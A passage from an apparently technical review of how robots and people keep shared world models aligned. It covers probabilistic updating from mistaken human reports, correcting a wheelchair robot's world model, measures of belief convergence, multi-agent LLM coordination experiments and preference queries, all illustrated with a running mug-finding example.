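3. It does the same with the likelihood of the person's latest sentence, which can be negative, such as "The bag is not in front of Building 8."

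Across 150 searches, the robot took an average of 1,054 steps when it used both its camera and the person's sentences, compared with 2,021 with only the camera and 1,804 with only the sentences. The two sources complemented each other because the person's security cameras covered only part of the area and the robot could detect the bag only within 25 metres. However, whenever a security camera covered the bag, the person saw its true position on a map. The test therefore shows that a robot can use vague descriptions, but not that it can cope with a person who is mistaken.

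### When the person may be wrong

Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, address mistaken reports directly. Their method considers two explanations for each report. Either the report is true of the object the robot is looking for, or it is false (or about something else) and tells the robot nothing. The robot's new belief is a mixture,

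p(x | D) = γ₀ p(x) + γ₁ p(x | D, report true)

where p(x) is its belief before report D, and γ₀ and γ₁ are the probabilities of the two explanations given the report. The robot calculates them by Bayes' rule from the person's usual error rate and from how well the report fits what it already believed.

The 90% example can be written this way. Suppose the person truly knows where the mug is 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two places at random, so that they are right 90% of the time overall. When they say "shelf", the probability that they were guessing is

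γ₀ = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.24

The new probability of the shelf is 0.24 × 0.4 + 0.76 × 1, which is again about 0.857. If the person says "dishwasher", γ₀ is only 0.17, because that answer agrees with the robot's prior belief.

So the method treats surprising reports as less reliable. This is sensible on average, but in a disagreement it can lead the robot to discount a correct answer. In one of Wakayama and Ahmed's examples, the method rated a false report that matched the robot's expectations as more reliable than a true one that did not. If the robot and the person share a mistake about the mug, the person's answer will make the robot more confident in it.

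The researchers tested the method in a simulated search for four rock specimens on Mars. A simulated astronaut sent reports based on images from a rover (10% false-report rate) and a drone (20%). Each version of the rover made 20 attempts.

| How the rover used the astronaut's reports | Attempts that found all four specimens | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Trusted every report | 0 | 1.4 |
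| Gave possible explanations fixed, equal weights | 14 | 3.4 |
| Calculated the weights but kept only the likeliest explanation | 5 | 2.15 |
| Calculated the weights and kept every explanation | 19 | 3.95 |

A rover that trusted every report did worse than one that received no reports, partly because false reports moved the probability away from where the specimens really were. The astronaut also often left out whether a specimen was large or round, and this rover applied each such report to both specimens of that mineral.

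The main comparison also made the rover's task easier by giving it the astronaut's true error rates. When the researchers varied the rates, the rover succeeded less often if it underestimated them. They recommend overestimating the error rate when in doubt.

The method assumes that false reports are spread evenly over the possible phrases, but someone who is wrong about where a mug is will usually name the place where it is normally kept. Suppose the person says "shelf" 99% of the time when the mug is there and 30% of the time when it is in the dishwasher. The answer "shelf" then raises the probability of the shelf to only 69%, while "dishwasher" makes the robot 99% sure of the dishwasher. The robot should be more convinced when someone who expected the mug to be on the shelf says it isn't there than when they say it is.

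A robot can also learn how reliable someone is. Muesing (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, describes a surveillance system that does this for the operators who help it identify what it is tracking. The system starts with a rough estimate of how each operator responds to each type of target and refines it as reports come in, though Muesing tested it only with simulated operators. A household robot might begin as though it had checked ten of a person's answers and found nine correct. If six of the next ten turn out to be right, its estimate falls to 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the answer "shelf" then raises the probability of the shelf to 0.67 instead of 0.857. A single figure per person is crude, because the same person may be very reliable about what they put away themselves and unreliable about what their flatmate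 did.

### A wheelchair robot that accepts corrections

Besch and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, let the person's objection change the robot's model directly. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments, who steer it with a joystick while the robot completes actions such as grasping. The person starts the exchange by asking why something isn't possible, so the robot doesn't have to choose a question.

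The robot has a database of the kinds of object it knows, a world model that lists the objects it has currently located, and an action model. The action model lists which actions are available, which are blocked and what condition each blocked action lacks. A question about a failed action can reveal one of five *divergences*:

| Divergence | What the person assumes | What the robot's models contain | Can the person correct the robot? |
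|---|---|---|---|
| General, object | The robot knows about pineapples | No such object in the database | No, this needs an expert |
| Specific, object | The robot has located the purple mug | A known kind of mug, but none located | Yes |
| General, action | The robot can cut an apple | No cutting action | No, this needs an expert |
| Specific, action | The robot can pour from the thermos now | Pouring is blocked because the thermos is not in the gripper | Yes |
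| False | The robot cannot grasp the apple | Grasping the apple is available | Yes, if an object is in fact missing from the world model |

To find out which one applies, a language model (Mistral Small 3.2, which runs on a computer next to the robot) extracts the action and the object from the person's question and searches the robot's models in four steps:

1. It looks for the object in the database. If nothing matches, the robot explains that it doesn't know this kind of object.
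2. It looks for the action among those now available. If it finds it, the robot replies that the action is possible after all.
3. It looks for the object in the world model. If the object isn't there, the robot explains that it hasn't located one.
4. It looks for the action among those that are blocked. If it finds it, the robot names the missing condition. Otherwise, the robot explains that it has not learned the action.

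The search does not require a model of the person, because the robot works out what they assume from their question.

The person can accept the explanation or dispute it. If the robot explains that it can't open the microwave because its world model lists the microwave as already open, the person can object that the microwave is closed. The language model then finds the entry that the objection refers to and overwrites it, which also changes the list of available actions.

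The procedure for an object missing from the world model is more cautious. The model first searches the camera image for the object. If it finds a match, it suggests moving the wheelchair to get a better view, so that the robot's normal perception can detect the object. If there is no match or the move doesn't help, it adds the object to the world model based on the person's report. The person then steers the gripper towards the object to give its position. This step is partly a safeguard against mistaken reports, since it is hard to steer a gripper to an object that isn't there.

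Besch and colleagues tried the system on the real robot in two short sequences, with the experimenters as users. In the second, the robot accepted corrections about a greenish cup and a thermos, then offered the blocked actions again and carried them out. They also evaluated parts of the system on 40 recorded episodes, each with an image, a world model and a question. They ran each episode three times and averaged the scores from an author and the same language model.

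| What the system had to do | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Name the condition that blocks an action | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to move for a better view, or report that the object isn't there | 16 | 78.1% |

A version that received the image but not the robot's models did considerably worse on all three, which is to be expected because the image doesn't show what those models contain.

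Many of the failures in the second row came from odd names in the robot's database. The kitchen cabinet, for example, was named "ikea_bagganas" after the product, and the model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy from 78.8% to 92.4%, a gain of four or five replies out of 33. The researchers wrote the dictionary after looking at failures in the same test, so it may help less with new objects.

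The scores measure only the explanations and the suggested movements. The only evidence that the robot can correctly change its world model after an objection comes from two sequences on the real robot, neither of which included a mistaken user. There was no user study, so the tests don't show whether people with motor impairments would find the explanations clear or know when to dispute them.

### Out-of-date answers and conflicts with a sensor

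A robot can catch many bad updates later if it stores where a fact came from as well as the fact itself. For the mug, the record might be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | The blue mug with the chipped rim is on the shelf |
| Source | The person, who said they saw it there |
| Time of the sighting | 8:10 |
| Time of the answer | 11:00 |
| Previous evidence | The camera saw a blue mug in the dishwasher at 9:30 |

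In this record, the person's information appears to contradict the camera's sighting. But the sighting is more recent, so both may be right, and somebody probably moved the mug in between. If the robot had stored only the time of the answer, it would have treated the person's information as newer.

A robot that relies on old answers will tend to search places where things used to be, and it will make more errors as the answers age. The standard remedy is the prediction step in Sitdhipol and colleagues' method. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.857 to a mug being on the shelf, and a mug on the shelf has a 20% chance of being moved to the dishwasher each hour. If nobody unloads the dishwasher, the probability that the mug is on the shelf falls to 0.69 after one hour and 0.44 after three. By then the robot should try the dishwasher first, even without new information. The assumed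 rate of change should depend on what the answer describes, since mugs move more often than cabinets.

If the person and a sensor disagree about the same moment, overwriting keeps whichever report arrived last. The stored fact may switch back and forth as the camera and the person give new reports, or the robot may act on the person's word and fail. Overwriting suits Besch and colleagues' robot fairly well because its user is sitting in front of the microwave and can see the door. It would be riskier with a user in another room, particularly if the robot is about to push a bowl through a door it wrongly believes is open. A robot can reduce these risks by keeping both reports, taking a closer look (as in the work on recorded images), and checking the condition with its own sensors before any action that could break something.

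### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who says "shelf" three times may be repeating a single memory from breakfast. If the robot treats each answer as independent, its probability that the mug is on the shelf rises to 0.998. After the camera sees no mug there, the probability is still 0.96, compared with 0.24 if the robot had counted the answer once. A robot that makes this mistake typically becomes very confident after a long conversation but is right no more often than after a short one.

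Muesing's thesis addresses this problem by making the probability of each report depend on the same operator's previous report as well as on the target. A household robot could use a simpler rule and count an answer again only if it has a new basis, for instance if the person has since gone to look. Two people's answers can also come from a single source, as when the flatmate says the mug is on the shelf because the person told them so.

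A person can also repeat the robot's own belief back to it. The surveillance system shows the operator the probabilities it has already calculated, so the operator's report may partly repeat them. Or suppose the robot says, "I think your mug is in the dishwasher", and the person agrees. If they would agree 95% of the time when the robot is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement raises the probability that the mug is there from 0.6 to only 0.67. A robot that treated the agreement as an independent answer with 90% reliability would raise it to 0.93. The robot should therefore record whether it stated its own view before the person answered.

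### Updating the wrong object

A true answer does harm if the robot applies it to the wrong thing. In an early test of Besch and colleagues' system, the language model treated a "greenish mug" as being in the world model because there was a green apple. Speech can also introduce errors. Wakayama and Ahmed imagine a person reporting a good "calcite specimen" near the centre of a crater and the robot receiving "cow sight specimen".

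When the robot applies an answer to the wrong object, that object's record often becomes wrong while the intended object's record stays wrong. The robot may then see a mug that its model places in another room, or the person may have to repeat the correction. To prevent this, the robot can repeat the answer with a detail that identifies the object: "So the blue one with the chipped rim is on the shelf?"

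If the robot is still unsure which object the person means, it can weight the update for each candidate by the probability that the person meant it. Suppose there are two blue mugs, and the robot is 70% sure which one the person means. For that mug, a full update would raise the probability that it is on the shelf from 0.4 to 0.857, so a partial update gives about 0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. Wakayama and Ahmed's full method works this way for several objects, but also adjusts the 70% according to which mug the person's report fits better. The search on Mars showed that keeping both possibilities is safer than committing to the more likely one.

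### Facts that should have changed too

The mug's location may be connected to the locations of other objects. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.4 probability that somebody has unloaded the dishwasher, in which case both the mug and a cereal bowl are on the shelf. Otherwise, both are still in the dishwasher. When the person says the mug is on the shelf, the probability that somebody unloaded the dishwasher rises to 0.857, and the probability that the bowl is on the shelf should rise to the same value. A robot that stores a separate belief for each object leaves the bowl's probability at 0.4, so it will fetch the mug from the shelf and then go to the dishwasher for the bowl.

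Thomason and colleagues' system stores its beliefs in this separate form, with one distribution for each role in the request. Besch and colleagues' robot handles actions better because it derives the available actions from its world model. If the person corrects its belief about the microwave door, every action that depends on the door changes too. But correcting its belief about one object will not change its belief about another unless somebody has written a rule connecting them.

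A belief over whole world states would update the bowl's location automatically, but it takes far more computation. A method that needs less computation is to store the common cause, in this case whether somebody unloaded the dishwasher, and calculate the locations from it. The robot could also mark everything it last saw in the dishwasher as doubtful and check those items when it next needs them. Either way, the robot has to keep an answer about the mug from affecting unrelated beliefs, such as those about the hall lamp.

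## Checking whether the two models now agree

After an answer changes the robot's world model, the robot still has to check whether it and the person now believe the same thing. Agreement is easy to confuse with the robot's model being true or the task succeeding, but any one of the three can occur without the others.

### Agreement, truth and success

| Beliefs after the conversation | Where the mug is | Do they agree? | Is the robot right? | Does the robot bring the mug? |
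|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think it is in the dishwasher | In the dishwasher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both think it is in the dishwasher | On the study desk | Yes | No | No |
| Both think it is in the dishwasher | On the draining board beside it | Yes | No | Yes, because it sees the mug on arrival |
| Both think it is in the dishwasher | In the dishwasher, but the door is jammed | Yes | Yes | No |
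| The robot thinks dishwasher, the person thinks shelf | In the dishwasher | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the dangerous case. Suppose the robot asks, "Dishwasher or shelf?" The person remembers that a flatmate cleared the table and replies, "The dishwasher, then." The two models now agree about where the mug is, but both are wrong. In one respect this is worse than disagreeing, because a disagreement at least shows that somebody is mistaken.

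Measuring only success would miss this kind of error whenever the robot succeeds by luck, as in the third row. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026) therefore score beliefs and actions separately in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*. They generated 350 scenarios in which reports from robots and sensors arrive one at a time and bear on whether something is normal or faulty. After each report, they compare a language model's probability with the one the evidence supports. The accuracy of the four small models they tested rose and fell as reports arrived, so a check at the end alone would have missed large errors in the middle.

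Their standard is whether the evidence supports a belief, which can differ from whether the belief is true. A robot that saw the mug go into the dishwasher has good reason to believe it is there, even if a flatmate has since taken it to the study.

### Counting differences

If each model is a set of facts, the simplest measure of disagreement is the count of differing facts that Moorman and colleagues plan to use, called the *edit distance*. They plan to apply it to the robot's and the person's models, and separately to the person's model and the truth. The difference matters in this example:

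| Fact | Robot | Person | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Dishwasher | Shelf | Study desk |
| Hall lamp | On | On | Off |
| Kitchen door | Closed | Open | Closed |

The robot's and the person's models are two edits apart. The robot's model is two edits from the truth and the person's is three. If the person accepts the robot's belief that the mug is in the dishwasher, the distance between the models falls to one, but neither gets closer to the truth because the mug isn't there. Edit distance also gives the lamp the same weight as the mug, so a robot should count only the facts that matter to the task.

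For object locations, Kolb and colleagues instead report three distances in metres. One is between the robot's estimate of the person's beliefs and what the person actually believes. The other two are how far the person's beliefs and the robot's own beliefs are from the truth. None of these directly compares the robot's beliefs with the person's. If both place the mug 4 metres from its true location, the spots they chose could be the same or as much as 8 metres apart.

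The measure also misses swaps between objects of the same class. If the robot's model and the person's model place the same two mugs in swapped positions, the distance between the models is zero. Kolb and colleagues address this by giving any object that matters individually its own class, such as "blue mug with a chipped rim".

Average accuracy is a poor measure of agreement. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, a study of military teams, calculates a team's shared awareness as the average of its members' individual scores. Suppose a robot and a person are each right about two of four yes-or-no facts. They agree on all four if they are right about the same two, and on none if each is right about the two the other gets wrong, but their average accuracy is 50% in both cases.

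### Asking the person during the task

All these measures require finding out what the person believes. The usual method is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique*, or SAGAT, in which researchers pause a task and question the person about their surroundings. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear and relevant, with answers that are plainly right or wrong. A related technique, SPAM, asks the questions while the person keeps working. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found more evidence for the validity of SAGAT than of other probing techniques, but also found concerns about its usability. Few people would want a household robot to pause a task to question them.

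*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) used SAGAT to test a robot's estimate of what people believed. Thirty participants played a version of Overcooked in which they could see only part of the kitchen. Every 30 seconds, the game paused for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was. The researchers then replayed the games and used a program to predict each answer from what the person had been able to see.

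Even when the simulated robot could see the whole kitchen, its predictions scored only 55% to 75% on average, with half a point for nearly right answers. Players usually had a chance to see the relevant changes but did not always seem to remember them. This is direct evidence that a record of what was visible is an imperfect guide to what a real person believes. But the score measures how well the robot predicted people's answers, not whether it shared their beliefs, since a robot can correctly predict that someone will look on the wrong shelf while knowing where the item is.

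### Measuring overlap between world graphs

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, compare two parties' *world graphs*. A world graph is a tree that runs from the house to its rooms, their furniture and the objects there. V₀ and V₁ are the sets of things that each party has seen. B₀ and B₁ also include everything that the other party has mentioned to them. The two main measures divide the number of things in both sets by the number in either:

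Observation convergence: OC = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

Belief convergence: BC = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|

The *alignment gap*, BC − OC, is meant to measure how much talking adds to what the parties have both seen, and it is zero when they exchange no messages.

Suppose the robot has seen a mug, a bowl and a plate, and the person has seen the bowl, the plate and a lamp. They share two of the four objects, so belief convergence and observation convergence are both 2/4 = 0.5. The robot then mentions the mug. The person's belief set now contains all four objects and the robot's still contains three, so belief convergence rises to 3/4 = 0.75. Observation convergence stays at 0.5 because the person has not seen the mug.

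Two more measures describe the messages themselves:

- *Information novelty* is the share of the things mentioned that the sender has seen and the receiver has not. The message about the mug scores 1.
- *Belief-sensitive messaging* compares that kind of mention with chance. It is the probability that a mentioned thing is new to the receiver, minus the probability that any thing the sender has seen is new to them. For the mug, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A negative value means that things new to the receiver make up a smaller share of what the sender mentions than of what the sender has seen.

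Now suppose the robot instead mentions a teapot that neither has seen. The measure adds the teapot only to the person's set, so belief convergence falls to 2/5 = 0.4. The robot presumably believes in the teapot too, so the measure counts a shared false belief as a disagreement. Adding the teapot to both sets would raise convergence to 3/5 = 0.6.

The measure also doesn't include where things are. If the robot thinks the mug is in the dishwasher and the person thinks it is on the shelf, both sets contain "mug" and the two count as agreeing. Storing each object with its location, such as "mug, dishwasher", would fix this. The sets would also need a way to drop entries, because they currently only grow, so a correction can't remove a mistake.

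### Two agents in a simulated house

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used these measures to test whether conversation aligns two agents' models. In theory it should help a great deal, because two agents who each see part of a house can plan as one if they share everything they observe, which is computationally far easier.

The tasks came from PARTNR, a benchmark of simulated household chores, such as putting a toy pineapple next to some toy food, then moving both to the kitchen shelves. A four-legged robot and a humanoid started in different rooms, each with a private world graph. Only the humanoid could clean, fill, pour or switch things on. A language model controlled each agent, the agents' physical skills always worked, and each task was limited to 10,000 simulator steps.

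The researchers selected 100 tasks and compared silent agents with agents that could send messages in ordinary English. In the "costed" conditions, an agent had to use a turn to send a message. In the "free" conditions, it could send one along with an action. The prompts told agents either to write sparingly or to write often. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Conflict rate | Messages per task |
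|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costed, sparing | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

The conflict rate is how often the agents choose the same action on the same target when both replan at the same time. Costed messages reduced it by 93 percentage points for Sonnet, 60 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41 for Mistral Large, but they also reduced the share of tasks completed by 17.7, 36.8 and 5.0 points respectively.

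The exact success rates should be read with some caution. The paper reports that the comparison used 80 tasks, after excluding 20 that did not finish properly in at least one condition. But none of the five rates corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 80, while all five correspond to whole numbers out of 51.

### Why did talking make things worse?

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute this to what the agents said. In the condition with penalized, sparing communication, 66% of the things the agents mentioned by their simulator names were things neither the sender nor the receiver had seen. Only 12% were things the sender had seen and the receiver had not. The researchers argue that the mentions of things neither agent had seen filled the receivers' belief sets and cancelled the benefit of the accurate ones.

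| Condition | Observation convergence | Belief convergence | Belief convergence without ungrounded mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Costed, sparing | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Free | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

(The last column adds the paper's alignment gap for grounded mentions to observation convergence.)

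The table supports part of this explanation. Without the ungrounded mentions, messages would have raised belief convergence above observation convergence in every condition. But belief convergence would still have been lower than for the silent agents, because agents that talked had seen fewer of the same things. Judging by the message logs, one reason may be that in several tasks one agent announced that a step was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped working, while silent agents carried on.

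The time spent sending messages probably doesn't explain the agents' lower success, because they sent only about four messages per task and had a limit of 10,000 steps. They also completed even fewer tasks when messages took up no time. That comparison isn't conclusive, though, because those conditions also changed the format of the agents' replies and, according to one of the paper's captions, the prompt.

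Free messages also became less useful. Belief-sensitive messaging fell from −0.085 to −0.232, and the agents repeated nearly identical status reports. The convergence comparison is less reliable here because agents with free messages usually wrote "the lamp" instead of the lamp's simulator name. In a check of 60 messages, the researchers' program found 15% of the references that another language model identified in free messages and 73% of those it identified in costed messages.

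Some "ungrounded" mentions were harmless. In one task, the robot asked the humanoid to put the toy food next to the toy pineapple. The toy food was counted as something neither had seen, although the instruction named it and the agents completed the whole task. Across the four conditions with messages, belief convergence rose as success fell, from 0.51 with 52.9% of tasks completed to 0.63 with 39.2%. Four conditions with one model can't establish a trend, but they don't support using belief convergence as a stand-in for success.

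### A kettle that nobody moved

In one of the logged tasks, two agents agreed on something false. They had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot said that the kettle was already in the entryway. The humanoid accepted this, even though it had just reported that it couldn't find the kettle.

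The robot then correctly reported that it had been unable to move the kettle because it did not know the kettle's location. The humanoid wrongly repeated that this part of the task was complete, and the robot agreed. They later gave up on the lamp and the backpack, and the humanoid finally reported putting the kettle on a chair. They had completed none of the task, whereas silent agents had completed 83% of it.

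The robot's second report could have corrected the mistake, but the humanoid trusted the robot's earlier claim over its latest one. Either agent could have settled the matter by looking in the entryway. The convergence measures largely miss this failure because the agents mostly referred to the objects in ordinary words, and the sets list objects without recording whether anyone has moved them.

These results are a reason for caution about conversations between language models, but they are weaker evidence about conversations with people, because both parties were models. All three models used were also old by 2026. A person who has just looked for a kettle is less likely than a model to accept that it has already been moved. The belief sets also assume that anyone told about an object believes what they were told, but a person may remain unconvinced.

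### Agreement without conversation

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, removed conversation altogether. They used 1,000 PARTNR tasks, again with a simulated human and a robot. In one condition, whenever the two were in the same room, the simulator updated both world graphs with the true position and state of every object that either knew about. The graphs then agreed on those objects immediately and accurately, without any communication.

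| Planner | Tasks completed, separate graphs | Tasks completed, synchronized graphs | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 54.3% | +17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 76.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 79.9% | −25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 82.2% | −23% |

Accurate agreement reduced the agents' search time for two of the three stronger planners, but did not noticeably change how many tasks any of the three completed. Because task completion did not noticeably drop, the results fit Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's view that bad messages caused much of the damage, though the two studies used different models and each setting here was run only once.

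The weakest planner did worse with better information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three ways communication can fail: the format loses information, an agent never sends it, or the receiver doesn't use it properly. Exact synchronization largely rules out the first two. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model could not tell why objects had appeared or moved in its graph. When it could also see what its partner was doing, it completed 62.3% of tasks. A person's equivalent would be hearing "Your flatmate put the mug in the dishwasher" instead of "The mug is in the dishwasher".

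In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), messages between agents helped more when the agents could see less of each other's work. But the messages only settled who would do what, so agents had little opportunity to invent objects, and each configuration had only six runs.

### Studies with people

Few studies have directly measured whether a robot and a real person agree about the state of a room. Moorman and colleagues' dinner-party experiment would do this, but it is still a proposal. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) paused a shared task at three points to ask participants about the robot and their surroundings. But a researcher was steering the robot, so the test measured people's awareness rather than their agreement with a robot's beliefs. Participants in GOMA's small user study rated how useful the assistants were, which doesn't show what the participants or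 the assistants believed.

Some evidence suggests that measuring a mismatch can help people correct it. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot. Those who received feedback based on the gap between what they intended and what the robot learned scored 80.9% of the maximum, compared with 73.4% for those who heard only how well the robot performed. The difference was barely significant, and only in a one-sided test. The mismatch was about how the robot learns rather than where things are.

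Asking people whether they feel aligned is easier but less informative, because two people who share a mistake can feel just as aligned as two people who are both right. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) recorded 25 sessions of people working with other people. Their sense of being aligned generally grew during the task and was higher when they could see a shared drawing.

Asking "Okay?" is a weak way for a household robot to check whether a person now agrees with it. Suppose the robot has told the person that the mug is in the dishwasher, and estimates a 0.7 probability that they believe it. If someone who believes it would say "okay" 98% of the time, and someone who doesn't would still say it 80% of the time to end the conversation, an "okay" raises the probability to only 0.74. Having the person restate the fact, as Moorman and colleagues propose, shows that they understood it, but people can repeat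 a claim they doubt.

Asking "Where would you look for it now?" is a better test. If 95% of people who believe the robot would answer "the dishwasher", and 20% of those who don't would say the same, that answer raises the probability that the person believes the robot to 0.92. Someone still has to open the dishwasher to find out whether the mug is there.

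## Comparing these questions with other ways of clarifying instructions and values

A robot can find out whether the mug is in the dishwasher by opening it, but this won't show which of two blue mugs the person meant or whether they would have been just as happy with a glass. Robots have other ways to learn about a person's meaning and preferences, and these differ in who can answer and in what happens if the answer is wrong.

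| | What is unknown | Who can know | Can the robot check by looking? | How long the answer stays valid | What follows from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question about the world state:** "Where is the mug?" | A fact about the environment | Anyone who has looked recently, including the robot | Usually | Until somebody moves the mug | A false entry in the world model and a wasted trip |
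| **Question about which object is meant:** "The one with the chipped rim?" | What the person's words refer to | The person | It can see the candidates, but not which one the person has in mind | Usually for one request | The wrong mug, or a true fact stored under the wrong mug |
| **Preference query:** "Your mug or a glass?" | What the person wants | The person, though they may be unsure | No | Often for weeks, if circumstances stay similar | The same unwanted choice on later errands |
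| **Correction or demonstration:** the person guides the robot's arm | How the person wants the task done | The person, as far as they can show it | It can see the movement, but not the reason for it | Until the task or the room changes | A habit learned from an accident |
| **Explanation by the robot:** "Your mug is in the dishwasher" | Why the robot's plan makes sense, which the person doesn't know | The robot, if its model is right | Yes, if the explanation is about the world state | As long as the fact it relies on | The person adopts the robot's mistake |

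The robot usually discovers an error about the mug's location when it reaches the place it expected to find the mug. An error about what the person wants can last for months, because the robot can't check it by looking and the person may put up with the wrong cup. Wu and colleagues give an extreme example of a question that depends on preference: whether the painting on the wall is beautiful.

### Which object the person means

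Only the person knows which object they meant, but the robot may need a better view before it can ask a sensible question. Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, using a robot arm with a camera on its hand. At each step, a vision-language model decides whether to move the camera, ask the user or select an object. They compared this method with three others that kept the camera still. One picked an object without asking, one asked the user to confirm one candidate at a time, and one offered a choice between descriptions of what it could see. They ran each method once in each of nine tabletop scenes.

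| Scenes | Moved the camera | Asked for confirmation | Offered a choice | Picked without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in view, but a label or other detail is hard to see (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| User has not said which of three medicines they want (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Requested medicine is out of view (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Number of scenes in which the robot chose the right object.)

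In the first five scenes, asking the user worked as well as moving the camera. Asking took one question each time, while the robot with the moving camera asked nothing but needed as many as 16 new views to tell two books apart. Moving the camera was necessary only when the medicine was out of view. In one of those scenes, both robots that asked offered the user only boxes they could already see, and the user accepted one. The robot with the moving camera told the user that it could not see the medicine yet and kept searching. "Dishwasher or shelf?" would likewise leave out the right answer if the mug were on the study desk.

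Better views also let the robot ask more specific questions. It could name the three medicines, whereas a robot with a fixed view had to ask about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". In one scene, the user answered that they wanted something for stomach and intestinal problems. Liu and Yang count the robot's choice as correct, though both the probiotic and the digestive tablets might fit that description.

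These are single trials in which the camera data never seriously conflicted with the user's input. Liu and Yang leave such conflicts to future work, and note that a user may know things about an object's history that can't be seen from its appearance.

### Preference queries

A preference query asks a person to choose between outcomes. To learn from the choice, the robot needs a model of how choices depend on what people want. The standard model gives each option a reward R, a number for how much the person values it, and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

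P(A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability that the person chooses each option depends only on the difference in reward between the two. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. The probability of choosing the better option is 0.73 when the difference is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3, so under this model people make mistakes mostly when the rewards are close.

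Suppose each minute of waiting lowers the reward by 1, and having the blue mug instead of a glass raises it by w. The robot assigns equal probability to the person caring about the mug (w = 3) and not caring (w = 0). It asks, "Would you rather have your blue mug in two minutes or a clean glass in one?"

| | Cares about the mug | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the mug | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
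| Reward for the glass | −1 | −1 |
| Difference | 2 | −1 |
| Probability of choosing the mug | 0.88 | 0.27 |

If the person chooses the mug, the probability that they care about it rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If they choose the glass, the probability falls to 0.14.

The robot can't learn where the mug is from either answer. The person was offered the mug in two minutes wherever it was, so its location doesn't change how likely they are to choose it. The robot still assigns a probability of 0.6 to the dishwasher and 0.4 to the shelf, and it still expects to lose 24 seconds if it goes to look without asking. If the person chooses the glass, the mug's location no longer matters for this errand. Asking them to choose between "the mug from the shelf" and "the mug from the dishwasher" would not help much, because their choice would depend on both what they want and where they think the mug is.

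One choice reveals little, even about preferences. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a comparison of two options yields at most 1 bit. They express its information gain as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. For the mug and the glass, the gain is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits.

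The second term keeps the robot from asking pointless questions. An earlier method, *volume removal*, favours questions whose answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method gives the highest possible score to a choice between two identical options, although the answer reveals nothing. Information gain scores the same question at 1 − 1 = 0. In their user studies, participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier.

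### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

A demonstration can reveal much more than a comparison because it shows a whole movement, but it is also harder to give. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning preferences, notes that people struggle to demonstrate tasks on robots with many joints, and that physically correcting a robot can be unsafe.

Bıyık and colleagues start with a demonstration and then ask for comparisons. In simulation, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But a simulated Fetch arm learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, which the researchers attribute to poorer demonstrations on that task.

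Fifteen people also trained a real Fetch arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the combination, both for how well the robot did the task and for future use. They didn't rate it as easier, and some complained about the roughly 45 seconds the robot took to prepare each comparison.

The researchers also offer a proof that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration supplies the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that has already seen one can choose better questions. This reasoning is convincing for a single question but less so for a series, because the robot chooses one question at a time and may miss questions that are useful only together.

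### When a demonstration leaves something out

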